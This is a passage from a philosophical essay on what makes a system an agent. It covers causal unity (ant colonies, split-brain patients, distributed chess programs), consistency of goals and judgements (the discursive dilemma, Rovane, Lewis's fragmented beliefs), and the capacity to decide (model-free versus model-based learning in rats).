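Only the bacterium acts in the interaction described. The person with the tremor is an agent in other respects, but the tremor is not something they do.

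Asymmetry is the hardest condition to state, because any system and its surroundings affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues considered saying that the agent supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They also considered measuring which side has more statistical influence on the other. But for most of the way down, someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it are in almost the same physical situation. They therefore wrote the condition in terms of control over the interaction:

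dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each change at a rate that depends on both. The last equation is asymmetrical because it represents the system changing some of those conditions, p, during a limited period T. The diver's muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeler often decides whether something counts as a condition or as an ordinary variable, so the equations don't yet give a mechanical test.

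They then describe a network of processes that would meet all three conditions. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. These dependencies give the system a boundary. The sugar around a bacterium lies outside the system because it does not depend on the bacterium, even though the bacterium depends on it. The system is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes.

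Barandiaran and colleagues want the whole system to do the adjusting. They argue that a subsystem that followed a fixed rule regardless of the state of the rest of the system would be more like an outside constraint on the agent than part of its agency. They are unsure what this implies for reflexes, which usually help an animal but operate largely on their own.

### Eight criteria for a cause in its own right

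Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, address the disappearing-agent objection. They want to show that an organism can cause what it does without having any mysterious power. They see three threats to this idea: what the organism does might be determined by its environment, by some part of it, or by its smallest particles. Their eight criteria are meant to answer all three.

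| Criterion | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings | Anything that outside forces pass straight through |
| Persistence | Lasting long enough to have effects, which organisms do by constantly rebuilding the same pattern | Momentary events |
| Endogenous activity | Starting activity from within and using outside information to adjust it | Machines that only respond to stimuli |
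| Holistic integration | Parts that influence one another so much that none determines the behaviour alone | Sets of separable mechanisms, one of which explains each action |
| Low-level indeterminacy | A microscopic state that does not completely fix what happens next | Systems whose particles settle everything in advance |
| Multiple realisability | Patterns that can have the same effect in many different microscopic arrangements | Systems whose behaviour follows every microscopic detail |
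| Historicity | Responses that evolution or learning has shaped, so that signals mean something to the system | Systems whose signals have effects but no meaning |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the whole system | Systems that are only a place where beliefs and desires occur |

Holistic integration is the criterion closest to causal unity. A bacterium's swimming depends on more than the pathway biologists can trace from the receptor that detects food to the flagellum that propels the cell. The bacterium's metabolic state constantly alters how that pathway works, so the same stimulus can have different results. Potter and Mitchell argue that the pathway looks self-contained only because experimenters hold everything else constant.

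A neuron that fires when it receives enough input within a short time is an example of multiple realisability, because many different arrangements of incoming signals would make it fire. If the arrangement had been slightly different, the neuron would still have fired, but if the total input had fallen below the threshold, it would not. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the neuron's firing depends on the general pattern rather than on the exact arrangement that realised it. This is a good argument, though it applies at least as well to computers, whose circuits treat a range of voltages as the same digit.

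Indeterminacy does much less to distinguish agents. Potter and Mitchell base it on quantum physics and say that it holds for every physical system, so it excludes nothing in our world. They consider it necessary because it allows higher-level patterns to make a difference. But the argument about the neuron would work just as well if physics were deterministic, and O'Brien's 80 per cent computer illustrates that chance alone gives a system no control.

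Potter and Mitchell argue that the whole agent causes its actions. They reject the view that beliefs and desires cause them and the agent is only where this happens. In their view, only a whole agent can have a belief, and an agent's causing its actions is the same thing as its having all these states, integrated and made meaningful by its history. Defenders of the standard theory could accept most of this, because integration helps explain what makes a person's mental states their own. Potter and Mitchell's version of agent causation is therefore much closer to the standard theory than Chisholm's is.

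### Whether an agent must produce itself

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, for the way a living cell makes the parts that in turn make the cell. The idea entered the theory of agency through enactivism, which understands cognition as an organism's activity in its environment rather than as computation (Tomczyk 2024, *I Act Therefore I Live?*). Many enactivists treat self-production as a necessary condition of agency, though not a sufficient one.

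One argument for this condition is that some things must mark themselves off from their surroundings. If every agent needed an observer to do this for it, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Organisms mark themselves off by continually rebuilding themselves, whereas a clock is a single thing because people have a use for it. Hans Jonas said in 1968 that people confer an artefact's identity on it, but that a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". Another argument is that events can be good or bad for an organism, whatever anyone else thinks, because it can fail to keep itself going.

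Functionalists object that this excludes artefacts by definition. A robot could not be an agent, however intelligently it behaved, because its designers decide where it ends. Functionalists think agency depends on what a system's parts do, not on where they came from, just as an artificial heart really pumps blood even though a factory made it. A patient in intensive care may need machines and nurses to maintain nearly every process in their body and still be an agent, able to refuse an operation.

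Enactivists reply that the condition concerns organisation, not biology. Varela proposed autonomy as a generalisation of self-production that could apply to non-living systems. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that the self-sustaining processes could be habits or patterns of brain activity. This also lets them explain why a hunger striker is an agent, since refusing food may sustain a political commitment while it damages the body. They exclude systems that only optimise a function someone else has fixed. Tomczyk expects that an autonomous artificial system, if anyone ever creates one, will be functionally indistinguishable from an organism without being biologically alive.

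The reply answers the charge that enactivists exclude artefacts by definition, but the argument about boundaries remains weak. A boundary can exist independently of observers even if it takes one to notice it. Anyone can find out which components affect a chess program's move by disconnecting them one at a time, and the result doesn't depend on what the designer intended. The argument about norms is harder to dismiss, because a lost game seems to matter only to the people who wanted the program to win. But people also get many of their goals from others. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this if the person makes the norm their own and is affected by success or failure, and a machine could in principle meet both conditions.

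Self-maintenance is also not enough to make something an agent. Candle flames and hurricanes keep themselves going for a while by drawing in energy, but we don't think they act. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity, the ability to detect that conditions are getting worse and do something about it. He thinks adaptivity comes in degrees, whereas self-production is all or nothing.

### An ant colony

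An ant colony is a useful test because its parts are separate animals. In 1989 Simon Goss and colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source by a bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other. At first the ants chose at random. Ants leave a scent as they walk, and those that took the short branch got back sooner. The scent on that branch therefore built up faster and attracted more ants. Before long nearly all the ants were using the short branch, although no ant had to compare the two.

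The ants' scent trails combined information from many ants, and the colony's choice depended on that information, so the colony has causal unity at least for this task. It also fits the biological accounts well. The workers raise new workers and repair the nest that shelters them, and the colony sends out foragers when it needs food. Most workers never reproduce, so natural selection favours behaviour that helps the colony, much as it favours cells that serve the body. Potter and Mitchell use the same reasoning about cells to argue that things are good or bad for the whole organism.

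The colony is rather inflexible, though. When Goss and colleagues added the short branch only after the ants had established a trail on the long one, most ants kept to the long branch. This inflexibility counts against intentional agency by O'Brien's standards, but it does not count against unity, since the ants persisted in the mistake together.

### One program on many machines

A program that runs on many machines has no single body. A chess program, for example, might divide its search among a thousand computers in different cities. Each computer examines a few lines of play and reports its scores, and the program combines them to choose a move. On the organisational account, this is one player because what any computer finds can change the move. A thousand copies of the program playing separate games are not one player, because even though they have the same code and make the same judgements,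 none of them can use what another has found.

If the connection between two groups of computers fails, each group may continue on its own and send a different move in the same game. One player can become two in this way even if nothing inside either group has changed. Distributed systems engineers call this kind of failure "split-brain".

On the stronger biological accounts, the program is not an agent whether or not the connection holds, because technicians replace its computers and keep the power on, and the computers would run without it. The accounts therefore differ on whether it is an agent. But the organisational account can still explain what joins the program's parts, because it doesn't require them to produce one another.

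### Split brains

In the second half of the twentieth century, surgeons in the United States treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives information from the left side of the visual field. In a typical experiment, a researcher briefly shows the word "key" on the left of a screen. The patient says they saw nothing, but their left hand picks out a key from several hidden objects.

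Thomas Nagel concluded in 1971 that split-brain cases create difficulties for the ordinary idea of "a single subject of experience and action", according to *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter describes two opposing intuitions. One is that the patient has two minds, each its own centre of conscious agency, and the other is that the patient is one of us.

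The experiments also show how the hemispheres can exchange information despite the operation. In one that Schechter describes to WashU in *Splitting the difference* (2018), the left hand seems to trace an answer on the back of the right hand, passing information from one hemisphere to the other through the skin. One might take this as evidence that the patient is still a single system using an unusual channel, or that two agents are communicating.

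The left hand's behaviour might not be anyone's action. A review of Schechter's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares it with "anarchic hand", a condition in which a person's hand moves compulsively and against their wishes. Perhaps the right hemisphere understands the word and the hand produces it involuntarily. Schechter thinks that intentional agency probably doesn't control the hand at all in anarchic-hand cases. An answer looks more deliberate than that if it suits the question and is produced another way when the usual route is blocked.

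The strongest objection to counting a split-brain patient as two agents is that these patients behave in a unified way outside the laboratory. Schechter replies in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* that it is unclear what conflicting intentions would look like when both hemispheres share a body. She also doubts that patients' everyday lives are as smooth as researchers have claimed. WashU cites a study of six patients, all of whom had significant problems at home. One hand would interfere with the other while a patient dressed, and some patients were so indecisive that making breakfast took hours. Six people with a history of severe epilepsy are a small and unusual sample, and ordinary indecision might explain the slow breakfasts. But it is hard to explain why one hand would interfere with the other without some loss of joint control.

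Other evidence suggests unity. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report where an object had appeared anywhere in the visual field, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But the patients could not compare objects on opposite sides of it. Pinto's team concluded that perception was divided but consciousness was not. Those who think such patients have two minds can answer that the hemispheres are still connected deeper in the brain and can cue each other through the body.

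Some philosophers hold that these patients have a single consciousness, although information available to one part of the brain is not available to others. Even if they are right, that would not settle whether the patient is one agent, because causal unity depends on which information can influence which behaviour. When the left hand picks out the key, the processes that control speech can't use the information that guides the hand. When the patient walks across a room, both hemispheres help to control the walk. The evidence fits partial unity, which varies with the task, better than it fits a fixed count of one agent or two.

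In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter argues that a split-brain subject has two minds but is one person, partly because neither hemisphere uses the thought "I" to distinguish itself from the other. She explains that people ordinarily tell themselves apart from others by the body they feel from the inside and move directly, and both hemispheres have the same body.

### How much coupling is enough

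Some philosophers extend agency beyond the body. Tomczyk argues that a person working closely with a smartphone or computer can form a single agent with it if each continuously affects the other, even though the person supplies all the intentions. But continuous mutual influence is too weak a test, because two opponents in a fast game of chess also have it. The phone is a better candidate than the opponent because what it stores helps determine a result the person is trying to produce. Even so, it doesn't help settle conflicts among the person's aims, so one can just as well call it a tool.

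Causal unity depends more on what the information passed between parts can change than on how much of it there is. Two opponents may exchange hundreds of moves in an evening, while a lookout can change a ship's course by shouting one word. No source offers a threshold, and the chess programs suggest that there isn't a sharp one. The programs could begin by sharing a library of openings, then warn each other of threats, and finally choose every move together. They would become one player gradually, although the last arrangement clearly differs from the first. Potter and Mitchell likewise treat all eight of their criteria as matters of degree, and suggest that existing mathematical measures of integration could help researchers compare systems. *Discovering Agents* gives a method for finding agents in causal models. The method decides which choices belong to the same agent by testing what responds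 to what.

If unity depends on the task, one system can contain several agents. Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to involve several levels of organisation, such as metabolism, the immune system and the brain. They also allow that self-sustaining systems may overlap. An ant can be a minimal agent within a colony that is also a minimal agent, and people can belong to companies that may be agents too.

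Not every collection of parts is an agent. Fred Cummins objected to the kitten example that if we treat the whole feline family as the system, the movement that warms the kitten comes from inside it. He took this to show that an agent's boundaries depend partly on the observer's perspective. But treating the family as one system doesn't give its members joint control. If the kitten's cries bring the mother over and guide what she does, there is some reason to treat them as a unit. If she would do the same for a silent kitten, we can explain what happens just as well by talking about the mother alone.

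### Unity over time

A system can also be unified over time, when information passes from one moment to another, usually through memory. This is separate from the unity of its parts at a single time. A patient with severe memory loss can coordinate eyes, hands and speech but can't carry out a plan that takes a week. A split-brain patient may remember appointments for months and still have trouble coordinating two hands.

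*The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* (Ferrero 2022) distinguishes mere continuity through time from a stronger identity that involves unity and integration. Strolling around a town all afternoon takes little more than continuity, but someone building a house has to lay foundations for walls they will put up months later, and then rely on that earlier work when they build the walls. Easwaran and Stern note that the ability to coordinate is usually very strong across one person's time slices and very weak between people.

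The memory doesn't have to be inside the system. A chess program that keeps no record of its earlier calculations can still play a whole game, because the position on the board preserves most of what it needs to choose its next move. It may seem to follow a plan, but if it has lost its reason for attacking on the left, it has to rediscover that reason or abandon the attack. Ants' scent trails similarly record where earlier foragers went, and fade unless later ones renew them. A patient with severe amnesia can use a diary in the same way, if they remember to read it and trust the person who wrote it.

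## Consistency among an agent's goals and judgements

A patient with amnesia can learn from a diary what they did yesterday and still undo it today. People with excellent memories also undo their own work. For example, someone may put money into savings every Monday and take it out every Friday. Their eyes, hands and memory work together on both days, so they do not lack causal unity, but they settle the conflict between saving and spending differently on Mondays and Fridays.

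Consistency of purpose is the degree to which a system's goals and judgements do not lead it to undo its own work. It differs from the coherence of credences, since someone saving money could update their credences flawlessly and still empty their savings account every Friday. It matters for agency because we usually identify agents by what they are trying to do. If a system reverses everything it does, it is hard to say what it is trying to do, or why we should call it one agent with two goals rather than two agents in one body.

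### Trading one goal against another

Suppose a coding agent has two goals, to make a program run fast and to keep its memory use low. The agent could add a cache, which stores earlier results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. The cache would save 3 seconds on each run and take up 200 megabytes. The agent adds it, but ten minutes later it checks the program's memory use and removes the cache. Then it measures the speed and puts the cache back. Each edit is a competent way to pursue one of the goals, but the agent could go on like this all day and achieve nothing.

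The agent lacks a stable exchange rate between its goals. Let k be the number of megabytes it will give up to save one second. The cache is worth having if 3k is greater than 200, so k must be above about 67. The agent would add the cache and keep it if k were fixed at 100, and would never add it if k were fixed at 50. But if k drifts between 50 and 100, the agent will keep adding and removing the cache. Some changes in the rate are reasonable. If the user explains that the program has to run on an old phone, removing the cache is a sensible response to new information.

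Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that theories of agency ought to take account of this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Instrumentalists attribute goals to a system because of a pattern in its behaviour. A system that kept undoing its own work would not show the pattern, so instrumentalist accounts of agency already require some consistency of purpose.
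2. Realists attribute goals because of particular internal representations. A system could have several such representations that conflict, so realist accounts do not require consistency.
3. Agents characteristically have mechanisms that help them trade off their goals in a relatively stable way, and they do in fact show some consistency.
4. Realists who explain agency by what a system represents and computes should therefore add these mechanisms to their accounts.

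An instrumentalist who watched the coding agent would soon stop using a desire for speed to predict its edits, because the predictions would fail half the time. A realist might find a representation of each goal in the model's activations, see that each one led to suitable edits, and conclude that the agent had both goals. Shea does not say which of them is right about representation, but he argues that the realist has left out a requirement that the agent's goals be consistent, which is already built into the instrumentalist's account.

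The step from the third premise to the conclusion needs support, since most animals also sleep, yet sleep doesn't belong in a theory of agency. Shea treats consistency differently because a system without stable trade-offs is worse at achieving any of its goals, however well it calculates the best means at each moment. In his example, a man at a buffet wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends to think well of him. If he prioritises eating at one moment and his reputation the next, he may end up with neither a good meal nor their respect. Shea adds that the danger grows as systems become more sophisticated. A thermostat has only one temperature to maintain, so it has no competing goals, but a system with many goals and many ways of pursuing them can constantly undermine its own efforts.

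These reasons support Shea's proposal that agency comes in degrees, with mechanisms for consistency as one dimension alongside the sophistication of a system's mechanisms for pursuing goals. Dung's profile of agency leaves out consistency but could easily include it. The argument does not show that a system without mechanisms for consistency is not an agent at all. The coding agent still seems to act each time it adds or removes the cache.

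Judging that a system is inconsistent also requires some prior idea of its goals. In the *Odyssey*, Penelope weaves a shroud by day and unpicks it by night. This would be inconsistent if she wanted to finish the shroud, but she has promised to choose a new husband when it is done, and she wants to delay. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to estimate goals from behaviour and to find them in a model's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, the same is true of consistency of purpose. Still, some interpretations predict behaviour better than others when circumstances change. Penelope would stop unpicking the shroud if her suitors went home, and one can look for a similar change that would make the coding agent leave the cache alone.

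### The discursive dilemma

Judgements, like goals, can conflict. Suppose three people run a village hall. They have to decide whether it needs a new roof (p), whether they can afford one (q), and whether both are true (p and q), in which case they will hire a builder.

| | Needs a roof (p) | Can afford one (q) | Both (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
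| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. A committee that acted on all three results might cancel the winter's concerts because the roof is unsafe, set aside the money for a new roof, and then refuse to hire anyone to build it, leaving the hall empty and the money unspent.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle about courts that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Philip Pettit borrows a case from them in which three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, although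 a majority rejects each ground for it.

Other ways of counting votes do not remove the difficulty. Christian List and Pettit proved a general result about this in 2002, which the committee's votes illustrate. Suppose that a voting rule gives every member equal weight, treats every proposition alike, and always accepts either a proposition or its negation. Two members accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". Since the rule can depend only on the number of supporters, it must accept all three propositions or reject all three, and the committee contradicts itself either way. If the rule accepts them, the committee believes that each of p and q is true but that they are not both true. If it rejects them, the committee believes that neither is true but that both are.

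The committee could avoid the contradiction by voting on only some of the propositions. It could vote on p and q and infer the rest, in which case it would hire a builder against the wishes of Ben and Cleo. Or it could vote on the conjunction alone and hire nobody, but then it would have no agreed reason to give the villagers. The first method also gives members a reason to vote dishonestly. Ben thinks the hall needs a roof, but he can prevent the expense by voting that it doesn't. The committee would then officially believe that the roof is sound, which only Cleo thinks.

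In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit hold that an agent must represent its surroundings, have goals and act on both, and that its attitudes must meet certain standards of rationality, at least when conditions are favourable. A group that only counts votes can't ensure that its attitudes meet these standards, even if every member is perfectly rational. A group therefore needs a way to check its judgements against one another and revise them. In one procedure that List and Pettit discuss, members vote on each issue as it arises and compare the result with the group's earlier judgements. If they conflict, the members decide together which judgement to give up. The village committee might decide that it can't afford a roof after all, although Ana and Cleo still think it can. List and Pettit conclude that the judgements of a group like this are not simply a summary of its members' judgements,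 and that the group can be an agent in its own right.

A group needs to revise its judgements to keep them consistent, but adjusting the results of votes may not be the best way to do it. In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Rovane (2014) argues that the problem arises because people who vote the same way often have different reasons. Those reasons will lead them to vote differently on other issues, so the results are unlikely to look like the conclusions of a single reasoner. She thinks a group can do better if its members reason together from everything that any of them considers relevant.

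### Whether a body forces unity

Reasoning of this kind is central to Carol Rovane's general account of agency. In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, Rovane (2017) argues that an agent is just a set of intentional episodes, such as particular thoughts and actions, held together by a commitment to rational unity. An agent achieves this unity by working out what would be best given all the beliefs and values in the set, and then doing it. This commitment requires an agent to resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what its attitudes imply, and avoid circular rankings of its options.

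Rovane distinguishes a commitment from a behavioural tendency. People can be committed to something they often fail to do, provided they think they ought to do it and criticise themselves when they don't. The person who raids their savings every Friday could therefore meet her condition if they regarded Friday's spending as a failure. On Rovane's view, an infant could not meet it, because every human being starts out as what Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that follows its desires of the moment without caring which desires move it. People become agents by taking up projects that require them to unify their thoughts.

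Since projects create the need for unity, they also determine how far it extends. Rovane imagines a philosophy department planning its doctoral programme. If the professors just voted and a student asked why a course was compulsory, they could say only that the vote had gone that way. If they instead pool all their relevant thoughts and work out what those thoughts support together, the department has a reason to give, even if no single professor worked through all the reasoning. In Rovane's view, the department is then an agent. Some of each professor's thoughts belong to the department's point of view, and the rest belong to a point of view somewhat smaller than a whole human being's. She calls this rational fragmentation and does not consider it a fault.

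According to Rovane, she and Korsgaard agree that agents exist only through their own efforts to unify themselves, and that groups can be agents. But Korsgaard thinks a human being who acts at all must be a single agent, because a human being has to act and has only one body to act with. For example, someone who wants both to stay at a party and to leave can't do both at once with one body.

Rovane replies that having one body requires only that perception and movement work together. Many animals do this without being able to ask what would be best, all things considered. She also argues that even at a single moment, the thoughts in a professor's brain may belong to two points of view, one of them the department's.

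The split-brain patients whose hands interfered with each other while they dressed give some support to both philosophers. Each patient had one body, and this did not guarantee unity. But a shirt stays half-buttoned until the conflict ends, so anything that uses a body is under pressure to settle on one thing at a time. Agents without a biological body can face the same pressure, since the village committee has one bank account and a chess program that runs on a thousand machines can make only one move. This pressure alone does not keep an agent consistent very far into the future. The saver never has to deposit and withdraw money at the same moment, so having one body doesn't stop them from doing one and then the other. Explaining what is wrong with that requires appealing to a project that takes longer than a week, as Rovane does.

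Rovane's condition fits reflective agents but is too demanding for agency in general. O'Brien's cat settles a conflict between hunger and fear when she gives up the pigeon because the dog appears, but she has no commitment to rational unity and would never criticise herself for lacking it. Shea's condition can also apply to the cat, because it requires stable trade-offs but no view about what one ought to do.

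A machine might come closer to Rovane's condition than the cat does. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, analyses reflective self-consciousness partly as answerability, which involves forming commitments, keeping them over time, detecting conflicts and revising in response to error. Software can compare two stored statements and change one of them. It is harder to say when this would count as holding oneself to a standard rather than just following one more rule.

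Some philosophers use the link between agency and consistency to explain why people ought to be consistent. On their view, called constitutivism, the requirements of rationality bind us because being an agent partly consists in being subject to them. *Rationality, Shmationality* (Leffler 2024) criticises such theories. The title alludes to David Enoch's 2006 objection. Someone who learns that agents must be consistent could ask why they should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but free of the requirement. The objection doesn't affect Shea's argument, because Shea describes what agents are like without saying how anyone should behave.

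### Beliefs that never meet

Ordinary people are inconsistent most of the time without noticing. In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the street and the railway were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

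The village committee's judgements have the same structure as David's beliefs, yet David's did him no harm. He explained that his beliefs had been in separate fragments, which guided him in different situations. He could rely on his belief about the street when he walked along it, and on his belief about the railway when he took the train. He would have had trouble only with a task that needed all three beliefs, such as drawing a map. The committee has such a task from the start, because its decision about the builder depends on both of its other judgements.

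Easwaran and Stern allow that their conditions for coherence might apply to units even smaller than a person at one moment, which would include David's fragments. The fragments shared a value, since they all helped him get around Princeton. But nothing he did there required him to use them together, so he lost nothing by leaving them separate.

Keeping beliefs apart can even protect an agent from absurd conclusions. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every proposition. If David had accepted everything that followed from his beliefs taken together, he would have believed that Princeton was on the moon. He avoided this by drawing sensible conclusions within each fragment.

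David also could not have checked all his beliefs for hidden conflicts. A table listing every combination of true and false for 100 independent propositions would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which is more than 10³⁰. Quicker methods exist for many cases, but no finite agent can compare everything it believes with everything else it believes. If agency required complete consistency, there would be no agents. List and Pettit avoid this conclusion by requiring rationality only within feasible limits, and Rovane avoids it by requiring a commitment to rationality. David met Rovane's condition, since he gave up the inconsistent beliefs.

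### How much inconsistency an agent can bear

No one has proposed a figure for how much inconsistency is too much, but a simple model roughly illustrates how it affects progress. Suppose that each of the coding agent's edits either moves the work forward by one step or, with probability r, undoes one step. After n edits, the expected progress is n(1 − 2r) steps. If the agent undoes a step in a tenth of its edits, its expected progress after 100 edits is 80 steps. If it does so in half of them, its expected progress is zero.

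Even then the system would be failing, but it might still be an agent, since people can fail at everything they attempt and still be agents. It still guides each edit and corrects it when something goes wrong, which is more than Davidson's climber did when he lost his grip. But it can't carry out a project that takes many edits. If the reversals came faster, so that it deleted each line before finishing it, it couldn't complete even one edit. How much inconsistency a system can tolerate therefore depends on how long its actions take, and the same system may be an agent over a few minutes but not over a month.

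Shea's argument concerns mechanisms, and these matter because a good record is not enough for consistency, which has to survive a change of task. Imagine two coding agents that have never reversed an edit. One has a stable exchange rate between speed and memory. The other has none, but its users have given it only tasks in which the two goals never conflicted. Once the second agent works on a program with a cache, which uses more memory to gain speed, it will start making and reversing the same edits.

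The mechanism doesn't have to be a separate part that detects conflicts. Shea allows that engineers might produce consistency through design or training, and a trained network could have a stable exchange rate that no single component represents. But it matters whether the mechanism belongs to the system. If a user reads every edit and forbids reversals, the program will improve steadily, but the user and the agent achieve this together. The same is true of a group of language-model agents whose edits would conflict without supervision. An agent that had learned to value a second at 100 megabytes would keep the cache every time without a supervisor, even if it had never considered the alternative.

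## The capacity to decide

Deciding means selecting one of several options that a system represents, based on the outcomes it expects from each and the value it places on them. A coding agent that always keeps the cache, without ever considering the alternative, has therefore not decided to keep it. A system that decides must represent at least two things it could do and something about where each would lead. Its selection must also depend on these representations, so that a different expectation or value could have changed it.

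A motion-sensitive light comes on when someone walks past, but it doesn't represent the possibility of staying off. *Agency in Humans and AI* groups such lights with single nerve cells as systems that start one of a fixed set of responses when a stimulus arrives and have very little agency. A woman who drives to her old office on the first morning of a new job is acting from habit, though she could have thought about where she was going. O'Brien's 80 per cent computer suppresses its desire-like state by chance, so even if it represented both possibilities, those representations would not explain which one came about.

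A model of the world is not enough for deciding either. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) compares several standard designs from artificial intelligence. A simple reflex agent, such as a thermostat, applies fixed rules to whatever it senses. A model-based reflex agent adds a simple internal model. A robot vacuum cleaner of this kind might avoid a staircase it sensed a minute ago, but the staircase still only triggers a rule. A utility-based agent compares how good the results of different actions would be, and only this last design clearly meets the definition of deciding.

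### The cat and the child

O'Brien contrasts the cat that gives up the pigeon with a hungry child who reaches for an apple. Her friend frowns and protests, and the child hesitates. O'Brien stipulates that the child's hesitation is more than a conditioned response to frowns. The child thinks the apple is her friend's and that it would be wrong to take it. After a little more thought, she decides to leave it.

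Both of them pursue a goal and both stop when the situation changes. But the dog frightens the cat and the fear makes her retreat, without her recognising that she could have gone on. The child recognises that she could take the apple or leave it, treats the fact that it belongs to someone else as a reason to leave it, and can see herself as open to criticism if she takes it. O'Brien turns these differences into two possible conditions on intentional agency:

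- **Reasons:** the agent can recognise reasons as reasons and respond to them.
- **Decision:** the agent can decide on one of two or more courses of action that seem to it to be open.

An agent could decide between options without recognising reasons for them, and vice versa. A shopper who imagines how two soups taste and picks the nicer one has decided between them, but need not have thought that the taste was a reason or that picking the other would have been a mistake. Someone who sees a toddler fall into a pond may recognise an overwhelming reason to jump in while seeing no other option.

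O'Brien is inclined to use the two conditions to distinguish kinds of intentional agent, so the cat would still count as an intentional agent. She points out that adults, children and cats are all moved by how things strike them, for example as delicious or threatening, and that careful deliberation often starts this way. If she is right, the capacity to decide develops from something the cat already has.

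Some cases may also fall between the cat's fear and the child's judgement. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* distinguishes actions done for reasons from unreflective actions that happen because they are in fact reasonable. The cat's retreat fits the second description. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that an animal can have reasons of its own without the conceptual abilities that let people apply the same thought in any context. A cat might have a reason to avoid this dog, here and now, but be unable to think about dogs in general. So a creature that fails the Reasons condition may still act for reasons in a more limited sense.

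O'Brien's cat is fictional. Whether real animals compare options is a question for experiments, and reinforcement learning makes the question precise.

### Habits and plans

Imagine a rat in a box with two levers. Lever L delivers cheese and lever R delivers water. From past rewards the rat has learned a value for each lever, Q(L) = 10 and Q(R) = 4. One way to choose is to take the action with the highest stored value, where s is the current situation:

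π(s) = argmax_a Q(s, a)

This is model-free control, because it uses no model of what the actions lead to. A planner uses model-based control. It has learned that L leads to cheese and R to water, and it works out the expected value of each action from this when needed.

Now suppose the rat eats some cheese away from the levers and becomes ill, so that cheese is worth nothing to it.

| | Value of L | Value of R | Lever pressed |
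|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, before the illness | 10 | 4 | L |
| Habitual system, after the illness | 10 | 4 | L |
| Planner, after the illness | 0 | 4 | R |

The habitual system still presses L because its stored value for L is still 10. It would have to press L and receive worthless cheese, probably several times, before that value fell below 4. The planner sets the value of cheese to 0, compares that with 4, and presses R at the first opportunity.

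The habitual system compares two predictions of reward and picks the higher. *Agency in Humans and AI* would count this as deciding, because its definition of decision-making allows selection by expected value "or other criteria". But the system meets only part of the stricter definition. It represents how good it is to press L without representing what pressing L would bring about, since the stored 10 contains no information about cheese. Daw notes in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that one of the most successful theories of how the brain chooses actions, based on the chemical dopamine, has animals learning whole sequences of actions by this simple method, without any search through the actions' consequences.

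Experiments with real rats suggest that they use both methods. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, with no lever present. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered pellets, and these rats pressed it less than rats that had learned to avoid a different food. This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Because the test provided no pellets, the rats could not learn during it that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced pellets and that the pellets made them ill.

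In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla tested rats that had learned to earn one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. After the rats had learned to avoid one of the foods, they cut back mainly on the action that had earned it. If the lever or chain had merely reminded them of a disgusting food and made them less willing to do anything, they would have cut back on both actions.

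Adams found in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food had lost its value, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing much as before. The usual interpretation is that the longer training had turned a planned action into a habit. Long training does not always have this effect, and attempts to reproduce it in people have had mixed results. The experiments with shorter training are good evidence that rats represent what their actions lead to, and so can decide in the sense defined above. They don't show that rats recognise reasons as such, as O'Brien's child does.

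### Whether every agent can decide

The rat that had made 500 presses was still an agent after its plan became a habit. People also do many things out of habit, such as typing and changing gear, and these are still actions rather than things that happen to them. If every action needed its own decision, most of what people do in an ordinary day would not count as action.

Perhaps an agent needs only the capacity to decide, even if it seldom decides. This weaker requirement allows an agent to act from habit, but it still excludes some plausible agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* describes the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan. It swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a reef to settle. The paper finds little reason to deny that the larva is an agent of a limited kind. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System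 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) goes further and argues that a system that reacts without planning can have intent. This matters because definitions of some harms, such as deception, refer to intent.

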